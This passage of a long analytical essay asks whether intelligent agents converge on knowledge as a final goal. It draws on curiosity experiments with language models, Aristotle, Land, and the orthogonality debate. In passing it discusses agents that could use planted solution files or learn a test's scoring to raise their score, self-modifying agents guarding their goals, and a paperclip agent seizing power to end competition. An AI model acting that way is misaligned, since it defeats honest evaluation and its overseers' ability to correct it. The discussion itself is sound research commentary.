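Lidayan and colleagues explain that one reason for designers to install such a desire is that many common learning methods ignore how useful information will be later. A reward for gathering information can make up for this. They also cite a 2009 paper in which Singh and colleagues concluded that the best reward to give an agent depends on both the agent and the environments it will face.

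To find out whether intelligence itself produces a desire for knowledge for its own sake, we would have to study how agents acquire that desire. We could train a series of increasingly capable agents without rewarding any of them for learning, and see whether the more capable ones developed it. We could also compare equally capable agents with different training. If only those rewarded for learning developed the desire, their training would be the better explanation.

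## Tests of curiosity in language models

Language models are convenient to experiment on because a researcher can run the same model through a game fifty times, change one sentence of the instructions, and repeat the game fifty times. But companies train these models on a lot of writing by curious people and then train them to be helpful, so a model may explore or ask good questions even if it has no curiosity as an end in itself. Most experiments so far have measured whether models explore, whether they use what they find, and what they ask.

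### Learning recipes without a reward

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order. The flask filled if the recipe was right and stayed empty otherwise. The recipes never changed, and players had to find them by trial and error.

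After 12 practice turns, players had 144 turns to attempt any potion they liked. They then took an unannounced test in which they had to make every potion four times without seeing the results. The human players got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes.

| Player | Correct when free to choose a potion | Correct on the same six potions in the test | How often it chose the same potion twice running |
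|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B (Qwen) | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur (trained on psychology experiments) | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. In its median run, it got nearly every free turn right and then scored 17% in the test, the score of a player who knew exactly one of the six recipes. The instructions explained how the game worked but didn't give the models a goal. GPT-5 played like an agent whose only goal was to fill flasks, since one recipe fills as many flasks as six do.

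People, by contrast, failed on most of their free turns, partly because they kept attempting potions they couldn't yet make. They then did better in the test than they had before it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, which looks like terminal curiosity. But it may have taken the game as a test of whether it could learn all the recipes, or it may have played the way people in its training data play such games. It also gave up nothing by trying a new potion, because nobody was paying for full flasks, so even a very weak interest in the other recipes would have been enough for it to learn them.

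Researchers could make the experiment stricter by paying for each full flask and telling players truthfully that nothing else counts. A player who knew one recipe would then have no use for another. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, so finding the right one by trying them in turn takes 5.5 failures on average. A four-ingredient potion has 24, which raises the average to 11.5. A player paid 1 per flask would therefore give up an average of 5.5 to learn the first recipe or 11.5 to learn the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro might keep learning under those conditions, or it might start repeating itself like GPT-5.

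Low scores are ambiguous too. In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often. It failed on 93% of its free turns, so it was neither filling flasks nor learning recipes. When the researchers kept the structure of the game but replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose from 7% to 45%. In a different game, players filled nets with sea creatures, and switching from one creature to another was often the better choice. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Its behaviour with the potions may have come from a tendency to repeat itself rather than a lack of interest in the recipes.

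GPT-5's result was harder to change. The researchers had set it to do as little reasoning as possible. When they prompted it to think step by step, it still chose the same potion 98% of the time and scored only 32% in the test. Telling it to act as a student taking part for course credit made almost no difference. They also had a later model, GPT-5.4, play on a website like the one people had used. It scored 18% in the test and often repeated choices whether or not they worked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may play differently.

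Two capable models approached the same open-ended game in very different ways, which could come from how each company trained its model, from the reasoning settings or from how each model interpreted the instructions. The comparison is also effectively between only two players, because Molinaro and colleagues found little variety between runs of the same model. Fifty runs of GPT-5 are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 people playing once.

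### Solutions left in plain sight

GPT-5 had no practical reason to learn a second recipe, whereas *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested what models do with information that would plainly help them. The study used AI agents, here language models that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next. The researchers planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was working.

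For two sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called "solution.sh". Terminal-Bench involves jobs such as processing data from a command line, and SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing real software. In the third set, AppWorld, agents do everyday chores such as sending messages through simulated apps. For these tasks, the researchers added a command described as returning the complete solution.

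They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning:

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which the agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The gap was especially wide for gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. The description of the command appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but it used the command in only 0.5%. It completed 40.5% of the tasks without a planted solution, so running one command to get a reliable solution could have raised its chance of success by nearly 60 percentage points. An agent whose only goal was to finish the task should have been willing to run many more commands for that gain.

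The models could use a solution when they were told to. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 95% of runs when its instructions told it to find and run it, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. It lacked the instrumental curiosity to investigate something useful that it had not been looking for. An agent that simply wanted to know what was in the file would have opened it too, so the result also counts against terminal curiosity, at least about the agent's surroundings.

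The agents may have been curious about the solution but left it alone because they thought using it would be cheating. To look for deliberate refusals, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote just after finding a solution they didn't use. It found no run in which the agent suspected a trap. Depending on the model and the tasks, the agent wrote that it preferred its own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs. The agent never mentioned the solution in at least half of these runs.

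This check is limited because GLM-4.7 had to sort the runs into five categories, none of them about cheating, and because a model may have reasons it doesn't write down. Renaming the file gives better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers tried calling it "README.md", a standard name for a file of instructions. If gpt-oss-120b had been avoiding "solution.sh" because the name suggested cheating, it should have opened "README.md" more often. It opened the two about equally often, in 37.5% and 37.1% of runs.

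Inattention fits the results better than scruples do. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench as it first came across the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it went on to use the file in 53% of runs, even though the question didn't give it permission to cheat. The researchers did not report either check for AppWorld, where agents used the solution least, so scruples could still explain some of that result.

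Habit may also play a part. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to open a solution they had come across. Agents trained on AppWorld tasks completed more of those tasks than agents trained on a broader set, but used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for particular information and act on it without noticing anything else. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, and none worked.

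Telling the model to be curious didn't help much. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs. An instruction to explore first raised that to 29%, and adding an instruction to be curious raised it to 30%. Telling the model to investigate every file it found raised it to 37%.

Agents that investigate may still have a practical motive. For example, an agent that works hard to find out how a test is scored can use what it learns to get a better score.

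### Paying for information at a loss

The clearest way to separate the two motives is to test whether an agent will pay for information it can't use. Experiments on language models have mostly offered information that could help the model make a choice. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pay to uncover numbers that helped them pick the most valuable of several baskets of prizes. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between two options. In both experiments, seeking information may only have been a means to a better choice.

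*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) comes closer. Seven models could answer questions alone or consult an expert, which sometimes carried a score penalty. Three of them faced penalties so large that consulting guaranteed a loss, and all three kept consulting. The models understood at least the separate parts of the terms. All seven stated the penalty correctly at least 97% of the time and identified the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time.

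When the researchers told the models what score to expect from consulting, introducing a penalty made all seven ask for help more often, by between 0.7 and 12 percentage points. A strong desire for the right answer doesn't explain this. Someone with that desire might accept a lower score to get the answer, but a penalty shouldn't make her want it more. Replacing a penalty for waiting with a fixed fee of the same size also changed how often the models asked. They may have been reacting to the wording, or following a general habit of seeking help that they learned in training.

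The expert's answers were useful too, since they could help a model answer the question correctly. None of these three experiments offered a model a fact it knew it could not use, so this line of work still lacks the most direct test of terminal curiosity.

That test also requires the subject to give up something it values. Bennett and colleagues could be fairly sure that the people in their card experiment wanted 20 cents. Points may have no value to a model, in which case it gives up nothing by losing them. Success at a real task is probably a better thing to put at stake, because developers train models to achieve it. An experimenter could give an agent just enough commands to finish a job and put an interesting but irrelevant file nearby. Opening the file would use up a command that the agent needed. The experimenter would have to make the file's irrelevance clear to the agent and check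 that the agent was trying to finish the job.

### Questions in conversation

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that chatbots asked users in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it invited the user to explore gaps in knowledge, explanations, assumptions or alternatives, as in "What else might explain this?" They didn't count questions that only helped with the task or kept the conversation going, such as "What format should I use?" or "Would you like me to continue?"

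Between 17% and 28% of the questions in each collection were curious. The language model gpt-5-mini sorted the questions, and it agreed with human checkers about whether a question was curious in 92% of the cases they reviewed. People had written the assistant's replies in one of the four collections. The others include many conversations with older models, such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, and the researchers acknowledge that newer models may behave differently.

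They also say that they are describing behaviour, not an inner state. A question can thus be curious in their sense even when the speaker has no interest in the answer. A tutor who asks "What assumptions are you making?" usually wants her pupil to think, and may already know the answer. A chatbot also gives up nothing by asking. These counts therefore can't distinguish terminal curiosity from a wish to help the user, or either of them from a learned style of conversation.

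Companies have a reason to teach models that style. In a second part of the study, 50 people compared direct answers with curious questions and more routine ones. They mostly preferred the direct answers, but more often chose the curious questions as the ones that made them want to keep thinking about the topic. Questions that got them to reflect or explore did best.

We could learn more from the questions a chatbot asks when the answers can no longer help anyone. Suppose a user has solved her problem and is about to leave, and the chatbot can either say goodbye or ask how the problem arose. If it regularly asked, even when asking used up resources it needed for its next task, helpfulness would be a less likely explanation for the question.

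### Whether curiosity requires a particular mechanism

Researchers often call a method curious when it gathers information only as a means to complete a task. For example, *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic method that weighs the expected information gain of each medical inquiry against its cost.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems with a particular mechanism. Schmidhuber, the pioneer of curious programs, is a co-author. They start from the fact that a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. As the model works, its *context*, the text it can currently take into account, grows. The model responds differently because the context has changed, but the function that turns a context into a response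 stays the same. They conclude that today's agents try a variety of things at random but don't explore out of curiosity.

On their account, a curious agent meets four conditions:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes while it is working.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
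4. It keeps the improvement after the observations are no longer in its context.

An agent that also chose its own subjects to investigate would be curious in a further, open-ended sense.

The first condition excludes some methods that are already called curiosity. Several researchers have trained models with an extra reward for producing unusual text. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this reward depends on the model's own output and not on how the world responds. A model could earn it by writing varied answers without finding anything out.

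Models do learn within their context. A model shown a few examples of a pattern often gets better at predicting the next one, and some researchers interpret this as a kind of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning can meet the first two conditions, with some limitations.

They have good reason to accept it. KL-KSA, the ideal agent that seeks only knowledge, also applies a fixed formula, and only the probabilities it puts into the formula change. A language model's context could serve the same function as those probabilities, so fixed weights alone don't rule out curiosity. The disagreement is over the other two conditions.

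Amayuelas and colleagues argue that learning within the context fails the third condition because a model's actions depend on the reward for its task and the contents of its context, not on what it expects to learn. The agents that ignored planted solutions fit this description. But fixed weights don't settle this claim about how models choose, because a model could in principle have learned during training to prefer informative actions. Amayuelas and colleagues say that if the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it has none.

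They suggest a two-part behavioural test for such cases. First, the experimenter offers the agent several actions that are about equally good for its task and sees whether it prefers the most informative one. Second, the experimenter removes the internal signal that is supposed to produce this preference, and the preference should disappear. The first part resembles the monkeys' choice between two targets that led to the same amount of water. The second part is harder because the experimenter has to find the signal before removing it.

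The fourth condition is hard to defend as a requirement for wanting to know. A man with severe amnesia may forget every answer within minutes and still be desperate to hear it. Memory matters more if we are asking whether curiosity will make an agent more knowledgeable over the years, because a model that loses everything when its context ends is then at a disadvantage.

The four conditions also don't separate terminal from instrumental curiosity. An oil company's program might predict what lies underground, update its predictions, choose the most informative surveys and store the results. It would seem to meet all four conditions even if it did all this only to find oil. The tradition that Amayuelas and colleagues draw on adds a reward for learning itself, and that reward would make the curiosity terminal.

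Some systems built around language models have an interest in information that their designers built in. One is WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses about its surroundings in ordinary English and revises them based on what happens. It receives no reward for completing a task, and its actions depend on rewards for such things as prediction error. Amayuelas and colleagues, who describe the system, judge that it meets all four conditions without any change to the language model's weights.

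### Curiosity learned from people

The origin of curiosity is harder to trace in an ordinary language model. Such a model is trained on millions of questions, detective stories and accounts of scientists at work. It may generate a question about a useless fact because a person in the same situation would ask one.

Language models sometimes copy people's preferences, even when this lowers their expected payoff. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Qwen would adopt people's reported preference for one currency over another. They did so in 37.5% of runs when it didn't reduce the expected payoff, and in a smaller share of runs when it did. So a model that gave up a small part of its payoff for useless information might be copying the many people who do the same.

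A model's training data may even include the experiment being used to test it. In the game with nets, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like the people in the original study, but Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that it had trained on the published data. Researchers can reduce this problem by disguising the task. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 98% in the surprise test, so it wasn't relying on stories about alchemy. It could still have been copying how people approach puzzles in general.

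A model that learned to act curious by copying people may still want to find things out, just as a boy who began collecting fossils to be like his sister may now love fossils. We would need to know whether the model's interest guides its choices in unfamiliar situations, where it has no human example to follow, and whether the interest lasts when pursuing it requires giving up something else.

Developers can also train for curiosity on purpose. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, asked six models to write questions as if they came from various countries, and compared these with questions that people in those countries had posted online. LLaMA-3-8B, a small model, wrote the questions most like people's in style, and GPT-5 wrote the ones least like them. Further training on human questions reduced the difference between LLaMA-3-8B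 and people by up to half. But the models only had to write questions, which a model can learn to do convincingly without having any use for a reply.

In a 2024 post about Claude's character, Anthropic listed curiosity among the traits it wanted to train into the model. We should therefore expect Claude to express fascination with a subject whether or not it would give anything up to learn more about it.

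If such training led a model to seek knowledge even when the knowledge was useless and the model had to give something up to get it, the model would have a built-in drive. If the training changed only how the model talked, the model would sound curious but still pass up the knowledge whenever something else offered more reward. The model could talk the same way in both cases, so researchers would have to look at its choices.

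Researchers could also compare a model before and after its character training to see how much curiosity the training added. This is difficult at present because, as Engländer and colleagues point out, a model that has only had its first training on text can't yet work as an agent, so there is no good way to see what it would investigate. Even that early model would already have learned from the writing of curious people.

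## Whether curiosity shows that intelligence converges on knowledge as a final goal

Language models learn to ask questions from the writing of curious people, and people inherited their curiosity from ancestors who did well by finding things out. Both histories make it harder to use curiosity as evidence for the convergence claim. The argument from curiosity to that claim has three premises:

1. Intelligent beings are curious.
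2. Some of their curiosity is terminal.
3. Their terminal curiosity comes from their intelligence.

If all three are true, we might expect more intelligent agents, including machines, to hold knowledge as a final goal too, whatever goals they started with.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, but it gives the argument little support, because an agent with almost any goal needs to find things out. The second is probably true of many people, since many have given up money or accepted pain for answers they couldn't use. That leaves the third, which people have defended in very different ways for more than two thousand years.

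### The natural desire to know

Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that all people by nature desire to know. As a sign of this, he pointed to the pleasure we take in our senses apart from their usefulness. He thought we like sight best, even when we are not going to do anything, because it tells us the most about the world and shows us how things differ. This is close to the test that uses facts which cannot change a decision, since someone who looks around with nothing to do is probably not seeking help with a decision.

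Cicero, in *De Finibus*, added examples of people who pursued knowledge despite hardship or danger. He wrote that boys keep inquiring even when adults beat them for it, and that Archimedes was so absorbed in drawing figures in the sand that he didn't notice the enemy had taken his city. Pythagoras, Plato and Democritus, he wrote, travelled to distant countries to learn. These people may have had other motives too. For example, Cicero mentioned that boys love telling others what they have found out.

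Aristotle and Cicero were writing about human nature, and a desire can be natural to humans without coming from their intelligence. Cicero wrote that the mind always wants to be doing something, and that we can see this in infants and in every animal. If he was right, the restlessness behind our curiosity doesn't depend on the ability to reason well, which is a reason to think that our desire for knowledge doesn't come from our intelligence.

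Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding learning progress could apply to any learner. According to Dubey and Griffiths, he hypothesized that people's brains also reward learning progress, which leads people to ignore whatever is too easy or too hard to predict. Other researchers have used the same idea to get robots to explore unfamiliar surroundings.

A defender of the convergence claim could argue that a general learner does not know in advance which tasks it will face, so nobody can prepare it by rewarding it for those tasks. But it can improve its predictions wherever there is something to learn, and much of what it learns will be useful later. We might therefore expect any process that produces general learners, whether evolution or engineering, to make learning rewarding for them.

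Dubey and Griffiths' own theory gives a reason for doubt. Their ideal agent aims only to be ready for what it will encounter in the future, yet in some environments it behaves much like a learner that is rewarded for progress itself. So an agent can concentrate on what it can learn without valuing learning for its own sake.

### Land's will-to-think

Land's argument about reasoning itself starts from a well-known thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone to die. Land thinks this case is too easy, because Gandhi can judge the change in advance, and imagines a different pill. It would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict without the intelligence the pill would give him. Land calls the desire to take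 this pill the *will-to-think*.

Land then asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence to tell us what to do. Someone who answers no should take the pill. Someone who answers yes can either give reasons, and so rely on thought after all, or refuse to give any. He concludes that only those who put thinking first can think their position through without undermining it. He also expects minds that keep improving themselves to beat minds that hold back.

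But people can use thought to reach a decision without valuing thought above everything else. A man in a burning house may reason that he should stop reasoning and run. Similarly, Gandhi can think carefully about the pill and conclude that he cares more about saving lives than about becoming cleverer. He could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would regard as a loss.

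If Gandhi does take the pill, he may still want intelligence only as a means. Say that he expects to save 100 lives as he is, 1,000 if he takes the pill and keeps his values, and none if he takes it and loses them. If p is the chance that he keeps his values, he should take the pill whenever

1,000 · p > 100

which means whenever p is above 10%. An onlooker who saw him swallow it would not know whether he had a will-to-think or just liked the odds.

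### Intelligence or the life an animal leads

Someone who thinks human curiosity is a built-in drive can accept everything Aristotle and Cicero observed, but will trace it to natural selection. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) develop this kind of explanation for how people think about cause and effect. They argue that human thinking suits the human *niche*, meaning people's surroundings, limits and goals. In their view, organisms have brains in order to act in the world, and "*doing* is always the ultimate goal of *modeling*".

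Lange and Kording connect curiosity with several features of this niche: new things keep appearing, people see only part of what is going on, and they value understanding for its own sake. An agent in a different niche might have less use for curiosity, however intelligent it was. A chess program, for example, has all the rules and the full position, so it has a lot to calculate but no missing information about the game to gather.

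Some of Land's sympathisers note that curiosity seems to increase with intelligence as we go from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. The pattern is suggestive, but the four animals all evolved by natural selection, and an animal that can learn more has more to gain from being curious. We would therefore expect selection to make cleverer animals more curious, even if intelligence never produced curiosity by itself.

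So the third premise could mean either that reasoning well enough leads any mind to want knowledge for its own sake, or that the processes that produce intelligent minds usually make them curious as well. The line-up fits both readings, and choosing between them would take a different kind of evidence.

### How closely intelligence and curiosity go together in people

If intelligence makes people curious, more intelligent people should be more curious on average. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combines the results of many earlier studies to measure how personality relates to general mental ability. It reports correlations, which are 0 when two things have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. It also estimates what each correlation would be if the tests had no measurement error. The table includes two traits closely related to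 curiosity and two others for comparison.

| Trait | People tested | Correlation with general mental ability | After correction for errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 27,990 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Industriousness | 383,960 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Need for cognition (liking to think hard) | 9,476 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Compassion | 357,568 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Curiosity | 9,400 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

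A correlation of 0.17 is low. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent person will also be the more curious one in about 55% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. For interest in ideas, the figure is about 63%.

We can't tell from a correlation which trait affects the other. Curious people may learn more and then do better on tests that draw on what they know. We can partly check this with problems that depend less on knowledge. Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of 0.22 between curiosity and performance on tests of finding the rule behind a pattern, based on 73,707 people. Acquired knowledge is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The correlation for their broader category of reasoning about unfamiliar problems is 0.15, but it is based on only 1,171 people and is too uncertain to rule out zero.

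The figure for compassion is a problem for any argument for convergence based on these numbers. If 0.17 showed that intelligence leads to a love of knowledge, then 0.26 should show even more clearly that it leads to kindness. Yet *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which defends a version of convergence, accepts that a highly intelligent agent need not share human morality at all. The link with compassion also depends on which tests researchers use, and is slightly negative (−0.07) for the broader category of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

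These correlations also don't distinguish the two kinds of curiosity, because a person can score high on curiosity or interest in ideas and still be unwilling to give up anything for a useless fact. And they describe differences among people, who are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. A defender of the convergence claim could say that everyone in these studies is already intelligent enough to love knowledge, so small differences in ability shouldn't matter much. That would explain the low correlation, but the correlation would then be no evidence for the claim.

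### How far an observation should change our minds

An observation supports a claim if we would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. We multiply the odds we gave the claim before the observation by this ratio to get the odds we should give it afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

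Each row of the table below starts from a 10% probability that the convergence claim is true, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents make useful inquiries | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
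| People want to know useless facts | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A capable system wants to know useless facts, although nothing in its training encouraged this | 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% |

The first observation doesn't change the odds that the convergence claim is true, because we would expect useful inquiry from an agent with almost any goal. The second raises them only slightly, from 1:9 to 1.5:9 (from 10% to about 14%), because natural selection might well have made people curious even if the claim were false.

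In the third row, the odds become 25 to 9, or 74%, although this observation is less likely than the others if the claim is true. Its probability would then be only 50%, because the system might not yet be intelligent enough to have converged. But if the claim were false, we would have almost no other explanation for it. If researchers tested such a system and found no interest in useless facts, the likelihood ratio would be 50/98, and our probability would fall from 10% to about 5%.

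Today's language models don't belong in the third row, because they have learned from people who want to know useless facts. We might give a model a 50% chance of showing the same interest if the convergence claim were true, and a 40% chance if it were false. Seeing that interest would then raise our probability for the claim only from 10% to about 12%. So far, no experiment has clearly shown that a language model will give something up for a fact it knows it cannot use.

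We also can't count people and language models as two independent cases. Language models imitate people, so once we know that people are curious, we should expect the models to seem curious whether or not intelligence leads to curiosity. The second ratio should therefore be close to 1, which leaves us at about 14%, rather than the 20% we might reach by multiplying the odds by 1.5 twice.

Two people who agree about all of these ratios can still disagree about the conclusion. Someone who gave convergence a 50% chance before considering human curiosity would give it 60% afterward, while someone who started at 1% would still be below 2%. Much of the dispute about convergence is about this starting probability, which people usually settle by arguing about how minds work rather than by observing curious ones.

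### What we can conclude from agents we could design

The simplest argument against convergence is that we can describe equally intelligent agents with different goals. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximize a reward that someone has to define, and it seeks information only to get more reward. Orseau placed his knowledge-seeking agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that takes no actions and has no goal.

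Both agents are mathematical ideals, but their definitions show that very good prediction can serve different goals. AIXI reasons well without having knowledge as a final goal, which is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence must lead to that goal.

An engineer may have good reasons to prefer Orseau's agent to AIXI, but Orseau chose his agent's goal, just as a teacher chooses AIXI's rewards. A defender might still call Orseau's agent the more natural of the two. Orseau proved that, under certain conditions, his agent eventually acts as well as possible by its own goal, while AIXI can settle into behaviour that is worse than it could achieve. He also argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it needs a teacher to define its tasks, whereas an agent that seeks knowledge does not. But an agent with a fixed goal of making paperclips would need no teacher either.

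The design argument doesn't show which agents are likely to exist, just as a drawing of a car with four wheels of different sizes doesn't show how often to expect one on the road. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this either. Bostrom limits it to what is possible "in principle" in a version quoted by Jessica Taylor, who has written about Land's views.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the claim that it is about equally likely to go with any motivation. The design argument supports only the first claim and leaves the second open, though people sometimes read more into it. According to the essay, Armstrong also argues against an unnecessarily strong view, that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Someone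 can believe that most intelligent agents would come to love knowledge and still admit that some would not.

### The reply from training and competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes this more modest position and examines whether a brilliant paperclip-maker would survive long training, repeated changes to its own program, and competition with other agents.

One of its arguments is that a simple goal becomes hard to keep. People understand paperclips well enough to buy them, but an agent that has come to describe the world in terms of fields and particles must keep working out which arrangements count as paperclips. It must also keep wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of its training. According to the essay, such an agent would probably lose to rivals that want more intelligence and don't have these problems.

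Even a small burden could matter over time. Suppose two agents each double their resources every year, but one then loses 1% of its total to keeping its goal clear. Its rival will have 2.7 times as much after 100 years and about 23,000 times as much after 1,000 years. If the competition ends early, the burden may make no difference.

Valuing knowledge for its own sake uses up resources in the same way, however. An agent that spends 1% of its resources each year on facts it will never use falls behind just as fast. It also has to keep working out what counts as knowledge, because the number of bits it gains from a shuffled pack of cards depends on its list of hypotheses, and a new understanding of the world could change that list completely. The agent best suited to win would seek exactly the knowledge that helps it win.

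Defenders of convergence can reply that no agent knows in advance exactly which knowledge will help. Dubey and Griffiths mention Alexander Fleming, who came back from a holiday to find that mould in one of his dishes was keeping bacteria away. His curiosity about it led towards penicillin. An agent that investigated only what it expected to be useful might have washed the dish. If agents often underestimate how useful a discovery will be, agents that love knowledge for its own sake could do better than those that try to calculate its value.

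But this advantage comes from being bad at predicting what knowledge will be useful, and more intelligent agents should be better at predicting it. A love of knowledge might therefore help moderately intelligent agents most, and matter less as agents became more intelligent. However, more intelligent agents also work on harder problems, where usefulness may be just as difficult to predict. I do not know of any general result showing which effect is larger.

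The essay also draws on human history to argue that a narrow urge can grow into something much broader in an intelligent mind. Its examples are that people who evolved to explore the next valley went on to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and that a taste for status somehow helped produce rockets and abstract mathematics. It questions whether a superintelligent machine would understand gravity completely and still want only paperclips.

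These examples show that people's goals can change a great deal as they learn more, but the goals haven't all changed in the same direction. Someone with access to all of modern science may devote herself to prayer, money or collecting stamps. According to the essay, Taylor thinks an agent's values depend partly on its concepts and on how it thinks, so some of them will change as it becomes more intelligent. She does not go as far as Land, who thinks all of an agent's values will move towards more intelligence.

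One reader objected in a comment on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that ants are very successful without being clever. The reader suggested that if simple programs could replicate using few resources and copy useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of them might do better than a few highly intelligent agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the programs the reader described would adapt much faster.

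The essay calls a different objection "the real crux": an agent with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might gain power so quickly that it could stop all competition and keep its goal for good. The essay argues that even this agent would have to go on thinking hard to repair itself, control its successors and watch for new threats. That is probably right, but an agent would have these reasons to think whatever its goal was, so this one could study the universe for a million years only to protect its paperclips.

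### One goal among others

Even if intelligent agents came to love knowledge, they might love other things more. Cicero ranked the study of nature first among worthy activities, followed by public affairs and the virtues. A philosopher who agreed with him might still leave her studies to help run her city if it needed her badly enough.

Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and each bit of knowledge at 5. It must choose between a factory that will make 1,000 paperclips and a library from which it will learn 100 bits. The factory is worth 1,000 to it and the library 500, so it takes the factory. This agent holds knowledge as a final goal, as the convergence claim predicts, and still chooses paperclips. Convergence on knowledge would therefore not be enough to stop intelligent agents from filling the world with paperclips.

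Land needs the stronger conclusion that the desire for intelligence eventually takes priority over all others. Human curiosity gives little support for this. The people who paid to learn their lottery results early gave up less than 3% of their winnings, and very few people organise their whole lives around finding things out.

### What would count for and against the claim

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* names several findings that would count against its own view:

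- As models become more capable, they keep exactly the goals they were trained towards, even when their picture of the world changes completely.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited.
- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments.
- People and machines that reflect on narrow goals usually keep them.

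All of these concern how stable goals are or which agents win. Even the opposite findings would not establish the convergence claim, because an agent could abandon its original goal without coming to love knowledge. Researchers would need to test directly whether agents come to love knowledge.

Researchers could start with the experiment described earlier, in which increasingly capable agents get no reward for learning, and train the agents towards many different goals in simulated worlds without any human writing. At each level of ability, they could offer the agents useless facts in exchange for giving up some progress towards their goals. If the convergence claim is right, agents above some level of ability will start to accept these offers, whatever their original goals. If more capable agents instead became better at recognising useless facts and turned them down more often, that would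 count against the claim.

In a simulated world full of hidden opportunities, training could favour curious agents even if nobody rewarded curiosity directly. Their love of knowledge would then be a built-in drive, like ours. Such a result would support the idea that realistic training tends to make intelligent agents curious, but not the idea that intelligence alone is enough. To test the second idea, researchers would also need worlds where exploring rarely helped. If capable agents came to want useless facts even there, training would be a much less likely explanation.

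Researchers could also let an agent edit its own goals. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation implies that an agent that wants only paperclips should normally leave that goal alone. If many such agents added a desire for knowledge, that would be striking evidence for convergence. But an agent might add this desire because it knew it was bad at predicting which discoveries would lead to more paperclips. It would then have acquired one final goal as a means to another, as Bostrom's would-be parent might. An agent with that reason should make the new desire too weak to interfere with making paperclips, and should remove it once it could judge the value of discoveries for itself.
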